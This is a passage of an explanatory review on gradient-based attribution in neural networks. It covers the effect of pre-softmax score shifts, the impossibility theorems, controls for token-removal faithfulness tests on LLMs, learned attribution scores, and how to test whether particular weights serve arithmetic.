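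These experiments concern input gradients, but part of a model could have large weight gradients and little effect on predictions for the same reason. Ablation would reveal this, because removing the whole facade leaves the original model, which makes nearly the same predictions. The researchers trained the facade to mislead, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces something similar.

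### Gradients of scores and gradients of the loss

A gradient also depends on which output it starts from. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities. If the scores are f_i(x) and we add any function g(x) to all of them, the probability of answer i is

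exp(f_i + g) / Σ exp(f_j + g) = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j),

because the factor exp(g) cancels. The gradient of a single score, however, changes by the gradient of g.

Suppose two answers have the scores 2x and x. Subtracting 2x from both gives 0 and −x. The difference is still x, so the probabilities are the same, but the derivative of the first score with respect to x falls from 2 to 0. Someone who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that x no longer affected the probabilities.

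*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, an image network. An alteration of this kind made heatmaps computed from the raw scores highlight the upper left corner of the picture, but didn't change those computed from the probabilities.

Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why the gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful if they could be almost anything. They propose that the scores contain an implicit model of what each class of image looks like. Training networks to make this implicit model fit the data better improved the gradient maps, and making the fit worse degraded them. So a convincing map of a dog may partly show what dogs look like, not just what the network uses to tell a dog from a cat.

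Fine-tuning gradients avoid the problem with shifted scores. They are gradients of the loss, which depends only on probabilities, so adding g leaves the gradient with respect to every original weight unchanged. Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron scores avoid it too, because they use the probability of the right answer. But a study that takes the gradient of the right answer's raw score would be affected, even if the gradient is with respect to weights. Using the difference between two answers' raw scores would solve this, because g cancels.

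### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when researchers use them to infer how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as an empty input. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory.

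Suppose two models each take one input, x. The first computes x and the second computes 4x − 3x². Both give 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both. But if x rises to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.77. We can't tell from the score whether an output will rise or fall, but we can find out by running each model again at x = 1.1.

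The theorems show that these methods can fail, not that they usually do on the models people train. They also don't directly cover plain gradients, which are linear but not complete. In the example, the gradients of 1 and −2 correctly predict the direction of a small change.

Plain gradients are less reliable for large changes, such as removing a word or a weight. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, cites this as a reason to doubt gradient-based attribution to inputs. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which is promoting a model designed to be easier to interpret, but that interest doesn't affect the mathematical point.

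The theorems concern input features, but the researchers' advice to define the question first is also useful for weights. If the question is how removing certain weights affects arithmetic, the direct test is to remove them and run the model. Gradients can still narrow down which weights to try.

### Removing words from current language models

To test whether an attribution method finds the important words, researchers often keep the high-scoring words, remove the others, and measure how much the output changes. One such test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this test rewards methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and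 21 with plain gradients, and random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.087.

Their correction raises every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 keep 53 per cent of words on average, while their square roots, 0.5 and 0.9, keep 70 per cent. The researchers repeated the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and averaged the results over five datasets. In the table, higher is better both for keeping words, which measures how well the high-scoring words preserve the output, and for removing words, which measures how much the output changes without them.

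| Model | Test | Plain gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | keeping words | 0.500 | 0.427 |
| Mistral-7B | keeping words | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | removing words | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Mistral-7B | removing words | 0.490 | 0.499 |

Gradients beat random scores in three of the four comparisons. But Huang and Chan report that attribution methods mostly did better than random only when more than half of the words remained. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly.

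Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found that the result also depends on what happens to the removed tokens. They kept the top 20 per cent of tokens and compared them with 50 random sets of the same size. They tried both deleting the remaining tokens and replacing them with tokens from other texts. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserve the prediction less well than the chosen tokens. The table shows results for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

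| Model | Attribution method | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | gradient | 97.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Attention seems to identify the important tokens in Llama-3.2 when the test deletes tokens, but it does worse than chance when the test replaces them. The gradient results are high in both tests, which makes them better evidence.

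Gradients did much worse elsewhere. Across seven models and four English tasks, 14 of the 28 gradient results with deletion were below 50 per cent, compared with four of the 28 for attention. Some, such as 49.6, were too close to 50 to mean much, but GPT-2 scored 29.5 on the sentence task. In many of the bad cases, the gradients favoured function words at the start of the sentence. A good result for one model and task is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

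Both studies concern words, but similar controls would help with weights. The sets compared should contain the same number of weights, and the conclusion should still hold when the weights are replaced with values other than zero, since zeroing can itself cause damage.

### Learning which parts matter

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the attribution scores instead of computing them from a formula. Every part of the model, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method draws a random number k of parts to keep. It converts each score s into a share between 0 and 1,

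share = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + c))),

with c chosen so that the shares add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −1 and k = 1, the shares are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. Each part then keeps that share of its own output and takes the rest from a run on a different prompt. Finally, the method adjusts the scores to make the original answer more likely. Because k varies, the scores come to rank the parts by how much they help at every size of selection.

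This is closely related to gradient attribution. Arora and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent, the expected scores after one step are a version of Integrated Gradients, up to a small error. Later steps improve on these scores by computing new gradients while other parts of the model are already partly replaced. A formula that uses only the intact model can miss a part that becomes important when another is missing.

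On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method can find the parts of a model responsible for a task, the learned scores averaged 5.6 on the public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. In the researchers' own comparison, the learned scores also beat all the gradient methods tested, including Integrated Gradients. But the benchmark's measure is flawed because it can exceed 1 without limit and gives little weight to very small selections. On a second measure, which rewards finding a small set that preserves the answer, Integrated Gradients came close to the learned scores and sometimes beat them.

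The weaker gradient methods disagreed with the learned scores mainly about feed-forward blocks and much less about attention heads. This matters for Benchmark Profiling because it ablates only feed-forward weights, though it scores individual weights rather than whole blocks.

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to the weights that instruction training had changed in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the changes responsible for one behaviour, they restored different groups of weights to their earlier values and rewarded selections that removed the behaviour. The final selection contained 1 per cent of the weights. For comparison, they selected the same number using Expected Gradients, which takes gradients at random points between the old and new weights. Restoring either selection greatly weakened the behaviour, but the effects on other abilities differed.

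| Benchmark | Instruction-tuned model | Learned selection restored | Expected Gradients selection restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| IFEval | 74.7 | 71.7 | 47.5 |
| MMLU | 69.1 | 69.5 | 67.8 |

The method was not optimised to preserve these abilities, so the small losses are good evidence that the selection was fairly specific. They don't show that these are the only weights that could have removed the behaviour.

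The researchers argue that Bilodeau and colagues' theorems don't apply to their scores, which are neither complete nor linear. They also see their method as an answer to the call for methods that directly optimize the task of interest. Even if the theorems don't apply, the method may not work, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments. A trained selection can also overfit the prompts used to find it, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

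### Do these weights serve arithmetic?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on addition problems and scores each feed-forward weight by multiplying it by its gradient. The researcher then claims that the model uses the top-scoring 1 per cent of these weights for arithmetic.

The researcher should write down a prediction before ablating anything. For example, the prediction could be that ablating these weights will lower accuracy on new addition problems by at least 20 percentage points more than ablating random ones, and accuracy on history questions by at most 3 points more. Writing it down first guards against trying many settings and reporting only the one that worked. With ten independent comparisons and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent.

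The researcher can also use the gradients to predict how much the loss will change, then compare the prediction with the measured change. Madsen and colleagues require such agreement before calling an attribution faithful. If the predicted rise is 0.1 and the measured rise is 2, the ablation may still support the claim, but the gradient estimate was wrong.

Shuffled answers can help rule out that the scores only reflect the format of the problems. But just swapping the answers and recomputing the gradients could mislead. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 as the answer to 5 + 7. With the right target, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "12" is −0.1. If the shuffled target is "31", the derivative is 0.9, so the gradient may be even larger at the weights that produce the right sum. The score doesn't show that the sign has changed, because it uses the absolute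 value.

A better control is to train a separate copy of the model on shuffled answers, as Adebayo and colleagues did with images, and score its weights once it has memorized most of those answers. Another useful control is to have the model copy a number instead of adding two. If either control picks out weights whose removal hurts addition just as much, the original set may handle reading and writing numbers rather than addition itself.

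A randomly initialized model tests whether the architecture explains where the selected weights are. Its individual weights don't correspond to those of the trained model, so the researcher should compare the share of selected weights in each layer. If layer 20 contains 9 per cent of them in both models, that share is not a result of learning arithmetic. Pretraining also changes the sizes of weights, so it would help to include a model whose pretrained weights have been shuffled within each matrix, which preserves their sizes but destroys what they compute.

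Random sets of weights show how much damage to expect from removing that many weights. They should come from the same matrices and have similar sizes, because the score favours large weights. If b of M random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, a cautious estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

p = (b + 1) / (M + 1).

With 50 random sets and none as damaging, p is about 0.02. A low p rules out the explanation that removing any similar set would do as much harm. It doesn't rule out that the chosen weights serve language in general, which is why the researcher also needs unrelated benchmarks, preferably with answers of similar length and similar starting accuracy. These invented results would support the claim:

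| Weights ablated | Accuracy on addition (%) | Accuracy on history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 78 |
| Top weights for addition | 45 | 75 |
| Top weights for history | 76 | 52 |
| Matched random weights | 78 | 76 |

The low addition score in the second row could simply mean that addition is fragile, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The third row makes this less likely, because an ablation that greatly lowers the history score barely changes the addition score.

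Repeating the procedure with other random seeds and wordings tests whether the result was an accident of one run. Madsen and colleagues warn that equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions. The sets of weights found in different runs should overlap by clearly more than the tenth that weight sizes alone could produce. If they don't, but ablating each set in the same model still harms addition, many sets may contribute to arithmetic, and the claim about "these weights" is too specific. A claim that the weights learned arithmetic during fine-tuning would need other tests, such as restoring their values from before fine-tuning.

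The problems used to test the ablation should also differ from those used to choose the weights. Otherwise, the ablation might only show that the weights help the model recall answers it has seen. If removing the weights makes the model fail on 34 + 58, which was in the fine-tuning data, but not on 35 + 58, which wasn't, they probably help it recall memorized sums.
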